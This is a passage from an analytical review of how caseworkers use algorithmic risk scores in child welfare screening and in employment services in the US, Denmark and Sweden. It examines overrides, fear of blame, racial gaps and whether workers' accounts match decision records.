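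If the inferences are right, a supervisor who thinks only of her own position should follow the score. The worst she can expect from following it is a complaint from a colleague. If she overrides it and the boy is harmed, the file will contain the high score and her own explanation for overriding it. If she overrides it and he is fine, she may get no credit, because nobody is likely to check on a family that the office left alone.

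A screener can't override anything, but her recommendation stays in the record, so recommending an investigation would protect her even if the supervisor then screened the referral out. That may be part of why screeners ask whether they "have to" assign a high-risk case.

The safest choice for the supervisor burdens the family, which gets a visit from an investigator because the boy spent an hour alone after school. It could still be the better choice for the boy. Many children with very high scores are later placed outside the home, so a worker who follows a score out of fear will sometimes be acting on a useful warning.

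### Is anyone in a moral crumple zone?

Elish's term applies only to people who take the blame for something they had limited control over. Most of the workers in these accounts either take the blame or have limited control, but not both.

The Los Angeles supervisor is a poor example of a human taking the blame for an automated system. He was blamed, and he had little control over what the mother and her boyfriend did. But the form had produced a warning, and he had full control over the override that lowered it.

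Allegheny's screeners have limited control, since they can't override the default or see what produced the score. However, Kawakami and colleagues report no case in which a screener took the blame for a decision the tool had shaped. Fear of blame may affect what a screener recommends, but fear alone doesn't put her in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over.

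The supervisor who heard investigators' complaints comes closer to the pattern Elish describes, though on a very small scale. Managers wanted staff to follow high scores, the supervisor reluctantly followed one, and the investigator who got the case complained to the supervisor. Investigators never see the score, so this one blamed the supervisor's judgement and not the tool. Even so, the supervisor could have overridden the score, and the only consequence was a colleague's irritation.

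New Mexico fits the idea best. Workers there believed they could not act against a result of "safe". Collaborative Safety attributes this partly to training that left people unsure what they were allowed to do, and some staff had missed the training. Officials told Coda Story that workers had always been free to use their judgement. The head of the department's research bureau said that a worker who strongly believes a child is unsafe shouldn't walk away, "safety tool be damned". In February 2023 the department's former secretary told state legislators that investigators had wrongly treated the tool's result as final, an account that faults the staff's use of the tool and not the tool itself.

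A lawsuit over the death of James Dunklee Cruz similarly faults how investigators used the tool. The tool had classified the four-year-old as "safe with a plan" two months before a man he had named as his abuser killed him. The complaint alleges that investigators failed to rely on accurate facts.

Caution is still needed because the lawsuit is against the department, and Coda Story doesn't report that any individual worker was punished over the case. The workers' lack of control is also disputed. They filled in the checklist themselves, and the rules allowed them to use their judgement. If they couldn't do so in practice, the reasons were poor training, heavy caseloads and fear of their managers, which a different tool would not have removed.

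### Can a score protect the worker?

Some people see the opposite danger, that a tool lets workers avoid responsibility. Ernie Holland, who worked for New Mexico's department for 25 years, told Coda Story that a life-and-death decision is no longer personal "if you can hide behind an assessment tool". He was giving an opinion and didn't describe a worker who had done this. A former investigator came closer to describing it. She had usually made up her mind before she filled in the checklist, and she felt staff could manipulate it to justify a decision.

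Scherz also found that some Californian staff wanted a tool partly to protect themselves if anyone questioned their decisions. Most thought their existing forms were inadequate for this. One social worker complained about a rating sheet that had no rule linking ratings to decisions. He said he could mark every category high and close the case, or mark every category low and remove the child, and his supervisor would sign either way. A sheet like that would give him little protection, because someone could use the same ratings to argue for the opposite decision.

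Allegheny's high-risk default does connect a score to a decision, so it should protect workers better. It also does part of what O'Connell wanted, because the agency has said in advance which scores it expects staff to investigate. But a score of 19 protects a supervisor only if they send an investigator, and it counts against them if they don't. Fear of blame and the wish for protection can therefore lead to the same decision, so an observer can't easily tell which one led a supervisor to follow a high score.

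The protection also works only with people who see the score, and investigators don't see it. Several Allegheny workers wanted the tool to give them more than a number so that they could justify decisions to the people affected.

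## Do caseworkers think they have real authority over outcomes?

The answer depends on the kind of authority. Caseworkers usually have the formal authority to sign the decision, or share it with a supervisor. They disagree about how much practical authority they have, meaning the ability to depart from the tool without too much extra time, paperwork or trouble with managers. Few seem to think they have much say over whether the tool is corrected, changed or dropped.

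### Who signs

In Allegheny County, screeners make recommendations to supervisors, who decide. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the tool as "designed to complement, not replace, human decision-making", and its 2024 review says screeners always keep discretion over how to use the score. This accurately describes the rules, but a screener's discretion covers only her recommendation, which a supervisor can set aside.

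Formal authority can be much less clear. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration in 2019 and 2020. Two of them, sickness benefits and helping people return to work after a long illness, were close to the casework described here. For sickness benefits, software made 70 to 80 percent of the decisions by itself and passed the complicated cases to a caseworker with a suggested next step. Caseworkers handled every return-to-work case, and the software again suggested steps.

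In all four areas, it was unclear who was formally responsible for the decisions. Managers tended to think the IT department was, and Roehl and Crompvoets found no official document that divided up the work of overseeing the decisions. One head of department in sickness benefits found it hard to assess the quality of automated decisions and asked whether managers had to. Caseworkers who finish a partly automated decision can hardly be expected to know who answers for the automated part if their managers don't.

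### Room to disagree

Allegheny's screeners used the same tool under the same rules but described its influence very differently. One told Kawakami and colleagues that the score did a good job and was often right, but never changed a recommendation: "I decide whatever I think." Another hated the tool and thought it should have no role. A third called it little more than a nudge either way. Some other screeners felt obliged to follow high scores against their own judgement, partly because managers monitored overrides.

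All these accounts could be honest. A screener who usually agrees with the score rarely has a chance to find out how free she is to disagree with it. Disagreeing is also easier for a screener, who can write what she thinks and leave the conflict to someone else, than for a supervisor, who has to override the default and explain why.

One screener guessed that supervisors who sided with the score against a screener did so to "align with directives from administration". If that is right, screeners are free to disagree with the score, but their recommendations don't change what happens to the family.

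Workers may also misjudge their own independence. The screener who changed a recommendation in front of the researchers after seeing a high score had told them that this had never happened. Another admitted to following the tool more when in a hurry, so workers' practical authority may depend on how busy they are.

Staff in Larimer County, Colorado, had more discretion. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there in which teams of about five could see a risk score for some referrals but not others. No score came with a default decision, and the teams kept full control. They still consulted the tool in at least 73 percent of decisions. They could not simply have investigated the families with the highest scores, because a high score doesn't always come with an allegation that meets the legal requirements for an investigation.

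Grimon and Mills also estimated what a mandatory rule like Allegheny's would have added. They looked at children who scored 20 but were not investigated, and measured harm by later hospital visits associated with maltreatment. When teams had no access to the tool, harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average. When teams could see the score, it was only 0.1 above. Workers who were free to ignore a 20 therefore seem to have found many of the children whom a rule would have required them to investigate, although the difference is only weakly significant. The trial measured decisions and hospital visits, so it can't show whether these workers felt more in charge than those in Allegheny.

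### An argument to take to a manager

A caseworker's practical authority also depends on money and other people's cooperation. A Danish job-centre caseworker may be sure she needs a medical report, but her manager has to approve the cost. She may find a suitable internship, but the plan will probably fail if the unemployed person doesn't believe in it.

Some Danish caseworkers thought an algorithm could give them more authority. At a 2019 workshop on imagined algorithms, Flügge and colleagues found that the amount of discretion in a decision only partly explained whether caseworkers wanted help with it. The caseworkers saw more value in advice that would strengthen their case with a manager or a client.

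Suppose a caseworker has met a man with painful hands three times and is convinced that he needs to see a specialist. Software then predicts that he is likely to stay unemployed for a long time. The caseworker already believed this, so she learns nothing from the prediction. But it may still get her the money for the specialist, because her manager would now have to reject a statistical forecast as well as one employee's opinion. She is using the prediction to persuade her manager, and it would inform her own judgment only if it could change her mind.

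The difference matters because an argument helps the caseworker only when it supports what she already wants. If the software predicts that the man will find work within two months, the manager has a new reason to refuse, and she is in a weaker position than she would be without a prediction. Whether the tool adds to her authority would then depend on whether the prediction supported her or the manager.

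The caseworker who had pictured AI as Clippy may have sensed this danger. He said the AI's advice "should not be archived" and insisted that "it is still me who is the specialist". He didn't explain why he wanted no record, but a likely reason is that nobody could later hold the advice against a caseworker who had decided differently.

Using a prediction to persuade clients is more troubling than using it to persuade managers. A manager can ask how often the software is right, and can say no. But a caseworker may be able to cut an unemployed person's benefits, so telling them "most people in your situation benefited from this" can easily sound like an order.

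Some caseworkers did want information. One described clients who came home exhausted from an internship, and wondered whether another 14 days would make it easier or leave them just as tired. Advice on that question would help a caseworker who didn't know the answer. But all these hopes were about software that did not exist, and no caseworker in the study reported getting money from a manager by showing a prediction.

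### Feedback that went one way

Allegheny County required written explanations for overrides, partly to help it find errors in the scores. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that any replies they got tended to defend the score. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one worker said, explaining that staff were told why they were wrong even though they might have noticed something the algorithm had missed.

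The county and its staff may partly have been judging different things. The people who maintained the model could check whether it had calculated a score correctly from the records. When screeners called a score wrong, they often meant it was wrong about the family, for instance because a father in the records never saw the child. Both could be right, and explaining the calculation again would not answer the screeners' objection.

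Workers said they now had fewer critical discussions about the tool with each other, and they thought they disagreed with it less often. The county's 2024 review suggests that users may become more comfortable as such tools spread. But workers who have given up arguing about a score will also override it less, so a manager who only counted overrides could mistake this for growing trust.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in the review that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool and thought the county discounted their feedback. It presents the problem largely as a gap between perception and reality. Its plans include a training module for new staff, a clearer display that might give separate scores for different outcomes, and tailored feedback to screeners about which overrides improve or weaken their performance. These plans could help screeners use the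 tool better, but they don't include a new way for screeners to get the model corrected.

Staff have had some influence, however. According to the review, the rules for using the score changed partly because of suggestions from frontline staff. The county also added allegation categories to the model in response to staff, but workers who didn't know about the additions could not take them as a sign that asking for changes was worthwhile.

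Screeners also had a little control over individual scores through the categories they entered. One worker who knew that the categories affected the score tried not "to go super crazy on allegations", to avoid raising it unfairly.

Caseworkers who can't change a system can sometimes soften its effects. In Roehl and Crompvoets's study of return to work in a Danish municipality, the office relied in practice on its software supplier to manage the many small technical choices that affected decisions. An experienced caseworker there found the automatic messages cold and rigid, so she often told vulnerable clients beforehand what the messages would mean. This prepared her clients better but didn't change the messages. She thought some colleagues did the same, but said they didn't really discuss it with their manager.

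### What Allegheny's workers would change

During the same two visits to the Allegheny office, researchers asked 12 screeners and supervisors how they would improve the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten possible redesigns with them, most of them illustrated with a sketch. Because the interviews took place during working hours, not everyone saw every idea. Three of the ten were meant only to start a discussion. Workers judged the usefulness of the other seven:

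| Redesign | Workers' response |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove people and facts and recalculate the score | All eight thought it would help |
| Show which factors the tool used and which it left out | Six of eight found it helpful |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | Six of seven found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Say what is unusual about the case | Mostly favourable |
| Show the uncertainty of the score as a curve | Mixed, and most found the sketch unhelpful |
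| Show what happened in similar past cases | Six of nine found it at least somewhat useful, but several objected to comparing families |
| Show workers the outcomes of their own past decisions | Four of six expected it to help |

The most popular redesign would have given workers control over what went into the score. Workers said the rules made them include relatives who had nothing to do with the child's safety, including some who had died. One supervisor wanted a way to account for a father who had gone to jail ten years ago but was now "a productive citizen". Screeners could already discount such facts in their heads, but the original score stayed on the screen and went to the supervisor.

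Two screeners at first doubted they were qualified to adjust a score, or feared they would do it in a biased way. They suggested showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores. A supervisor wanted workers to explain each change in writing. In Wisconsin, by contrast, caseworkers had secretly altered a child's assessment to get the result they wanted.

But if a screener can remove every fact that she considers irrelevant, the score may simply match her own judgment and no longer help her notice something she had wrongly dismissed. Kawakami and colleagues leave open how much control a worker could have before this happened.

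Workers also wanted reasons they could give other people. A supervisor said it would help to see even the factors that should not have counted, because those factors could justify an override. A screener hoped that past cases would "back up and support what you're trying to recommend". Some of Allegheny's workers wanted arguments against the prediction they already had, whereas the Danish caseworkers had wanted a prediction to use as an argument.

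The uncertainty curve was less popular, probably because it gave workers no specific reason to question the score. One screener said it would only be more confusing, and two supervisors would have used only the curve's peak. A warning that something specific was unusual or missing was more useful to them. One worker remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had received treatment in another county. The tool had no record of the treatment and gave a low score, but staff had to screen the referral in. A note about missing records would have given them a reason to distrust the score.

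Some objections went beyond the display. One supervisor said of the past cases, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." The existing score also depends on how families with similar records fared, so no change to the screen would satisfy someone who rejects such comparisons altogether.

Workers were divided over whether they wanted to see the results of their own decisions. Some hoped to learn from their mistakes, and one screener imagined a friendly contest to find the best worker. A supervisor and another screener feared that managers would use the results to judge them, although the researchers had asked them to imagine that nobody else would see the results. Two years later, the county proposed tailored feedback on overrides, which could easily revive that fear.

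Workers in the same discussion thought they had little control over what eventually happened to a child. The supervisor who feared being judged said of referrals that had left the call centre, "I'm done with it." The screener sometimes looked up how a case had ended, but did not decide later cases differently because so much else could have affected the outcome. Another supervisor suggested judging decisions only by what happened in the next 90 days. After that, a child might enter foster care for a reason nobody at the hotline could have foreseen, such as a single mother's death.

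The workers, all in one office, were reacting to sketches of redesigns that the researchers did not build. Those who liked the idea of adjusting a score might not have time to do it during a shift.

### Does anything change when staff have a say?

Social workers operate these systems but are "rarely present in the decisions that set how a system behaves", according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). Their absence is not due to small numbers, since the United States had 221,791 licensed clinical social workers in 2020, more than any other group of licensed behavioural health specialists.

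The timing of consultation is part of the difficulty. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025), which is about overdose prevention, points out that researchers often ask frontline staff about a tool after the staff have used it for some time. By then they know how it behaves, but the structural changes they suggest are hard to make. The Allegheny interviews took place after about five years of use. But the Danish workshop showed that caseworkers can oversimplify their own work if they are asked while the software is only an idea.

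One way to avoid this problem is to let staff help design a tool and try it before it becomes part of their job. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) did this with social service practitioners and a generative AI tool, after working closely with one agency for 18 months. The practitioners could influence the tool while it was still easy to change. But the study doesn't show how an agency responds when staff object to a system the agency already depends on.

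Consultation may also change a system very little. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about three American public systems, including Allegheny's. They argue that agencies tend to record input in forms that don't limit what the agency can do, such as the number of meetings held, and then go ahead largely as planned. They are mainly concerned with input from the public. In the Allegheny documents, the people the county consulted include caseworkers and supervisors but not the families whose records the tool uses.

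Allegheny's staff therefore had a chance to speak when families did not, but their experience with written feedback still fits the argument fairly well. The added allegation categories are evidence against it, since the county changed the model at the staff's request. Official documents also provide only limited evidence of what an agency changed after an informal complaint.

Pandey and Saxena contrast such consultation with early participatory design, when trade unions took part in planning new technology at work. In one project, UTOPIA, the participants reached a legal agreement backed by the union, whose power did not depend on the employer. Allegheny's screeners could send comments, but the county did not have to act on them.

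There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 of an agency that changed or withdrew a working tool because it had given caseworkers a formal say. The closest case is an older one from Denmark, where caseworkers had no formal say either but were free to ignore the national profiling tool. The employment ministry gave the lack of systematic use as one reason for closing the tool's statistical part. Allegheny's screeners can't influence their county in this way because they are required to run the tool.

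## Do caseworkers' accounts match what they do?

One Allegheny screener told visiting researchers that the risk score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after seeing a high score. This could have been the first time the score mattered, but caseworkers' accounts of their own independence clearly need checking against their decisions, and several studies now make that possible. The studies mostly support caseworkers who say they don't follow scores blindly. They give less support to caseworkers' views of how much scores affect them, or of how much good they do by departing from the scores.

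### Two changed decisions in Colorado

Caseworkers in Douglas County described themselves much as the Allegheny screener did. One was surprised by a score but told colleagues, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." In transcripts of the county's team meetings, Wildeman and his co-authors found only two decisions that a high score had changed. One was the sexual abuse referral with a score of 20, where the team alerted colleagues who were already dealing with the child. In the other, the team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse because it lacked crucial information. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker went back to the child's lacerations. They could have come from scratching, but nobody had ruled out abuse, so the team changed its mind.

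The researchers also used a logit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether teams screened in more referrals as the score rose. They found no significant association (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04) and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely led caseworkers to reconsider.

The estimate is weak confirmation, mainly because it is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.04, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 for each point on the scale. At the top of that range, the odds of an investigation would be three times as high for a referral scoring 20 as for one scoring 1, and at the bottom they would be about one sixth as high. The sample is too small to distinguish between these possibilities, with at most 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams that could see a score.

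The regression also doesn't measure influence directly. A team that never saw a score would still tend to screen in high-scoring referrals if its own judgments of family histories roughly matched the model's scores. And if the score changed two decisions in a hundred, the coefficient would hardly change. To find out what the score changed, researchers have to compare teams that saw it with teams that didn't.

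The county's randomised trial made that comparison, and Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). According to Wildeman and his co-authors, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals, but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. This fits the transcripts well, since both changed decisions were moves towards caution after a high score. It also fits what the caseworkers said about themselves, provided "for the most part" allows for some exceptions.

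In its research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two more results from an earlier version of the trial paper. Staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, which matches what they had said on camera. The tool also cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, or 36 seconds of a 12-minute discussion.

A score can have larger effects elsewhere. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see a risk score beside the usual records, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and later maltreatment referrals fell. Little changed for children at lower risk. The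 Douglas caseworkers may have described their own decisions accurately, but their experience doesn't show that scores generally leave decisions unchanged.

### When the Allegheny tool displayed the wrong score

From August 2016 until December 2017, a technical fault caused Allegheny County's tool to display incorrect scores for some referrals, and the correct scores became available only later. This gave researchers an unplanned test of whether screeners simply followed the tool. If they did, their decisions should have followed the displayed score even when it was wrong.

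The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found screeners' decisions were closer to the correct scores than to the displayed ones. The department takes this as a sign that staff treated the tool as helpful extra information without relying on it too much.

The finding supports the screeners' claim that they checked scores against their own reading of a referral, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. Suppose a family has five earlier referrals and a parent who has been in jail. The correct score is 17, but the screen shows 6. The records that make the correct score high will also worry a screener who reads them, so her decision will match the correct score even if she never looks at the wrong one. Screeners probably paid some attention to the scores, because their decisions moved closer to the predicted risk of removal after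 the tool arrived. But the records they read themselves seem to have influenced their decisions more.

Another early study, by Chouldechova and colleagues in 2018, had screeners rate each referral from 1 to 3 for risk and again for the threat to the child's safety. The researchers multiplied the two ratings and found that decisions followed the product more closely than the tool. This is unsurprising, since the same screener supplied both the ratings and the recommendation. The finding shows that screeners were consistent, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

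The same study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" screen-ins. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) counted children instead and found that supervisors screened out 21 percent of those with the mandatory label. These rates suggest that at least some supervisors felt able to disagree with the tool, but they come from its first two years. The workers who described pressure to limit overrides spoke in 2021, and they thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. Override rates for each year up to 2021 would show whether they were right.

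Experience made a difference too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers' decisions tracked the scores more closely than senior workers' did. The Danish social workers' union had feared roughly this about new graduates, and the finding fits the Copenhagen evaluation, in which inexperienced staff were the most inclined to consult the labels. Newer workers may rely on the score because they are less sure of themselves. They may also have learned the job with the tool and come to notice the same things in a file that the score is based on. Neither explanation establishes whose decisions were better for children.

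### Did screeners narrow the racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues compared what workers decided with the Allegheny tool's help to what the tool would have decided alone. For the tool's decisions, they assumed the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. They applied this rule to referrals from August 2016 to May 2018.

Shortly before the researchers presented the paper at a conference in April 2022, county employees told them that the county used different data for its own analyses. The employees pointed out errors in the children's ID numbers and recommended other ways of excluding cases in which workers had no choice. The county sent a new dataset, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats all the calculations.

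| | Original analysis | New county data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would have screened in | 71.0% of Black and 51.0% of white children (gap of 20 points) | 67.9% and 50.0% (17.9 points) |
| Workers with the tool screened in | 61.8% and 52.8% (9 points) | 50.2% and 43.1% (7.1 points) |
| Workers before the tool screened in | 52.5% and 41.2% (11.3 points) | 50.5% and 42.7% (7.8 points) |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
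| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

In both analyses, the gap was much smaller under the workers than under the imaginary rule, so the main result held. The accuracy comparison reversed, and the researchers no longer thought they could say whether the workers or the tool was more accurate. Their measure was harsh in any case, because a decision to investigate counted as accurate only if the child was removed from home within two years or somebody reported the family again within two months. An investigation that led to useful help at home could count as a mistake. Tossing a coin would score about 50 percent on this measure, roughly the same as the workers and the tool.

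To explain the smaller gap, the researchers showed figures like these to the nine screeners and four supervisors they visited in July 2021 and asked what they thought. The workers weren't surprised, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by one of the researchers. Most thought the tool was racially biased because it uses records that are correlated with race, even though race is not one of its inputs.

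Six screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies. Black families have more such contact on average, so a worker who discounts old records will screen out more Black families without thinking about race. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did take race into account by allowing for biased reporting. One of them said many reports about African-American families were "bogus".

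The researchers also saw screeners reason this way. One referral scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Another scored only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the referral combined a drug allegation with young children, an earlier truancy report and worries about the children's teeth. The screener said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

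In a third case, a relative reported a couple for using cocaine and leaving their one-year-old unsupervised. The screener read the couple's old records only for evidence of drug use, saw a high score, and decided to investigate. An observer can't tell whether the score affected the decision, because the screener's own reasoning also led to it.

These examples make the workers' explanation plausible, but they don't prove it. The workers were explaining decisions made from 2016 to 2018 with a version of the tool that the county had since replaced, and other people had made some of those decisions. The workers had also just heard that the decisions reduced a racial gap, which could have influenced the reasons they gave. However, most of them took no credit for the reduction and called it an unintended side effect.

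A smaller gap is not necessarily a sign of good judgement either. If workers had followed the imaginary rule for 40 percent of children and tossed a coin for the rest, the gap would also have fallen from 17.9 points to about 7. Almost any way of deciding that relies less on the score, and is itself neutral about race, will narrow a gap that comes from the scores.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, call the comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to work without people. That is true, but Cheng and colleagues had already said so, and they were responding to critics who feared that an agency might one day automate the decision. The county's 2024 review lists their paper in its references but doesn't discuss it.

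Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared screening before and after the county adopted the tool. Before, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral that involved a Black child, and 6 points more likely even when the risk score would have been the same. Afterward, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly because of changes among high-risk referrals. In the new county data in the table, the gap fell much less, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, but those data count children rather than referrals and cover fewer years.

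The workers and the tool could each have corrected the other's bias. Suppose that a Black family and a white family both score 19. Before 2016, a screener was more likely to send an investigator to the Black family. A default that applies to every family scoring 19 treats the two alike, which narrows the gap between families with the same score. But Black families still get high scores more often, and workers narrow the part of the gap that comes from those scores when they discount old records. In the interviews, workers said a lot about the tool's bias, and some acknowledged biases of their own, but they said much less about how the tool might have reduced them.

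The randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, is helpful because it doesn't depend on comparing different years. In conversation, workers there stressed their cultural sensitivity and their wish for greater equality, and they may well have meant it. But Grimon and Mills found that access to a score still reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. The evidence comes from a small group, as Black children make up only 4 percent of the children the Larimer agency deals with.

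### A score that appeared only in the morning

In a large county in the western United States, a limitation in the case management system decided which teams could see a score. Teams there meet for an hour in the morning or afternoon to screen up to four referrals. From December 2021, the system could display a risk score in the morning sessions but not in the afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this to estimate what the score changed, without anyone having chosen which teams would see it. (Vaithianathan also worked on the Allegheny and Douglas tools.)

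The score had modest effects. When teams had it, they screened in fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of the screened-in families to a less intrusive form of assessment. Their decisions on high-risk referrals didn't change, and the effects faded over time.

Screeners in Allegheny and Douglas had said that they mostly ignored the middle of the scale, and these teams behaved as if they did too. The display used colours, so two referrals with almost the same predicted risk could appear in different colours. At the boundary between orange ("high") and red ("very high"), the red referrals were more likely to lead to an investigation. Most of the other boundaries made no difference.

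Talking to the screeners might also have suggested that use of the tool wasn't growing, but the records showed it rising. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that users became more comfortable with the tool and then either absorbed its lessons or stopped giving it weight. Either could explain why teams consulted the score more often while it affected them less. If users had absorbed its lessons, afternoon teams would also have changed, because staff sign up for sessions according to their own schedules. If they had stopped giving it weight, opening the score would have become a formality. The records show that somebody used the tool but don't show what the team thought of it.

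The experiment's estimates are also suggestive at best. Morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, partly because they received different kinds of reports, so the finding that the score reduced some investigations depends on how well the analysis adjusts for such differences. The paper describes its method as comparing changes in the two sessions from before to after the launch, but it also explains that unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible.

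### When Swedish caseworkers overrule the algorithm

Some Danish job-centre caseworkers said they could judge the risk of unemployment better than a statistical model. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) tested a similar claim by analysing 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service made about people who became unemployed in 2022.

After a remote meeting, the caseworker either leaves a jobseeker to look for work alone or assigns a programme such as coaching or vocational training. An algorithm with 26 inputs predicts how likely the person is to find work within six months and recommends one or the other. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it. Jobseekers book a time without knowing whom they will meet, so which caseworker they get is close to random. If one caseworker's clients do better than another's, the reason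 is unlikely to be that those clients were easier to help.

The service aims to help the people with the worst prospects, but also to use programmes where they make the most difference. These aims can conflict, because interview training may do little for somebody with very poor prospects and a lot for somebody with middling ones. A good caseworker could therefore make better decisions than even a perfect prediction of people's prospects would produce on its own.

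On average, the caseworkers made things worse on both counts. If programmes go to the people who need them most, those left to search alone should mostly find jobs. This group's employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm by this measure. Employment also fell the more often caseworkers departed from the recommendations. By the service's own figures, the algorithm classified only 68 percent of people correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification.

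The study also includes reasons that caseworkers wrote down when they made their decisions, which is rare. They had to give a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, and they did so 3,161 times, usually in their own words. When they wrote that clients would probably find work anyway, those clients did find work more often than a random selection would have, so the caseworkers evidently knew something about their prospects. Rambjer concludes that bad prediction alone probably doesn't explain the poor results, and that caseworkers were also pursuing other aims.

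Some of those aims may have been legitimate. The rules told caseworkers to consider jobseekers' preferences and whether they were about to start a job or course. A caseworker who listens to a jobseeker's objections to a programme may lower the employment rate and still be doing her job properly. Some apparent departures may not have been choices. The service had no single record of each decision, so Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months. A long wait for a place could then look like a caseworker's decision.

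Swedish caseworkers narrowed a gap between groups, as the Allegheny screeners did. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers evened this out by assigning more Swedish-born people to programmes. Employment among the Swedish-born then fell, while immigrants' employment stayed the same. Correcting an algorithm's bias can evidently make outcomes worse, though the Allegheny comparison doesn't measure as clearly whether the children were better off.

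The Danish caseworkers could still be right, because they meet the same person repeatedly and may learn things that a Swedish caseworker can't learn in one remote meeting. But these findings show that confidence in one's own judgement is poor evidence that the judgement is right.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Good for finding out | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | What workers believe, fear and want | Influence they haven't noticed or don't like to admit |
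| Observation | What a worker does just after seeing a score | Anything rare, since the Allegheny visits covered only seven recommendations made with the tool |
| Recorded meetings | The arguments colleagues use with each other | Private doubts, and what the team would have decided without the score |
| Decision records | Patterns across thousands of cases | The reasons, and whatever nobody wrote down |

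Of these methods, only interviews could have revealed the Allegheny workers' worries about the monthly override meetings, because the records look the same whether a supervisor follows a score out of fear or because they agree with it. But a randomised trial is far better than interviews for measuring how much a score changes decisions.

Every method also depends on an agency's permission. Cheng and colleagues thank Allegheny County for its openness and say that other agencies are often reluctant to share even public information. Much of what researchers know about American screeners therefore comes from an office that was willing to be studied, and a more secretive office might treat its staff differently. Douglas County's agreement bars the researchers from sharing the transcripts and requires them to eventually destroy the data, so nobody else can check how they interpreted the conversations.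 In Allegheny, the researchers learned that they had the wrong data only when the county told them.

The findings also depend on who takes part. Managers picked caseworkers to take part in Lyngby-Taarbæk, and those in Rotterdam were keen volunteers. Even an ordinary mix of staff can tilt the findings, since newer and senior workers differed in Allegheny. More than half of the screeners in the 2021 interviews had never done the job there without the tool.

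Screeners who are being observed by a researcher may want to look independent, or may follow the rules more carefully than usual. The screener who changed a recommendation during the visit felt obliged to follow the high score, but might have felt less obliged on an ordinary day. If so, the earlier claim never to have changed a recommendation could have been accurate, and the change during the visit could have been a misleading example of usual practice.

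Decision records avoid this problem, at least when workers don't expect anyone to study them. They would be more useful if they included workers' reasons, as some of the Swedish ones do. Allegheny's supervisors already have to write an explanation each time they override the high-risk default. Comparing those explanations with what later happened to the children would test the workers' judgement more directly than more interviews would.
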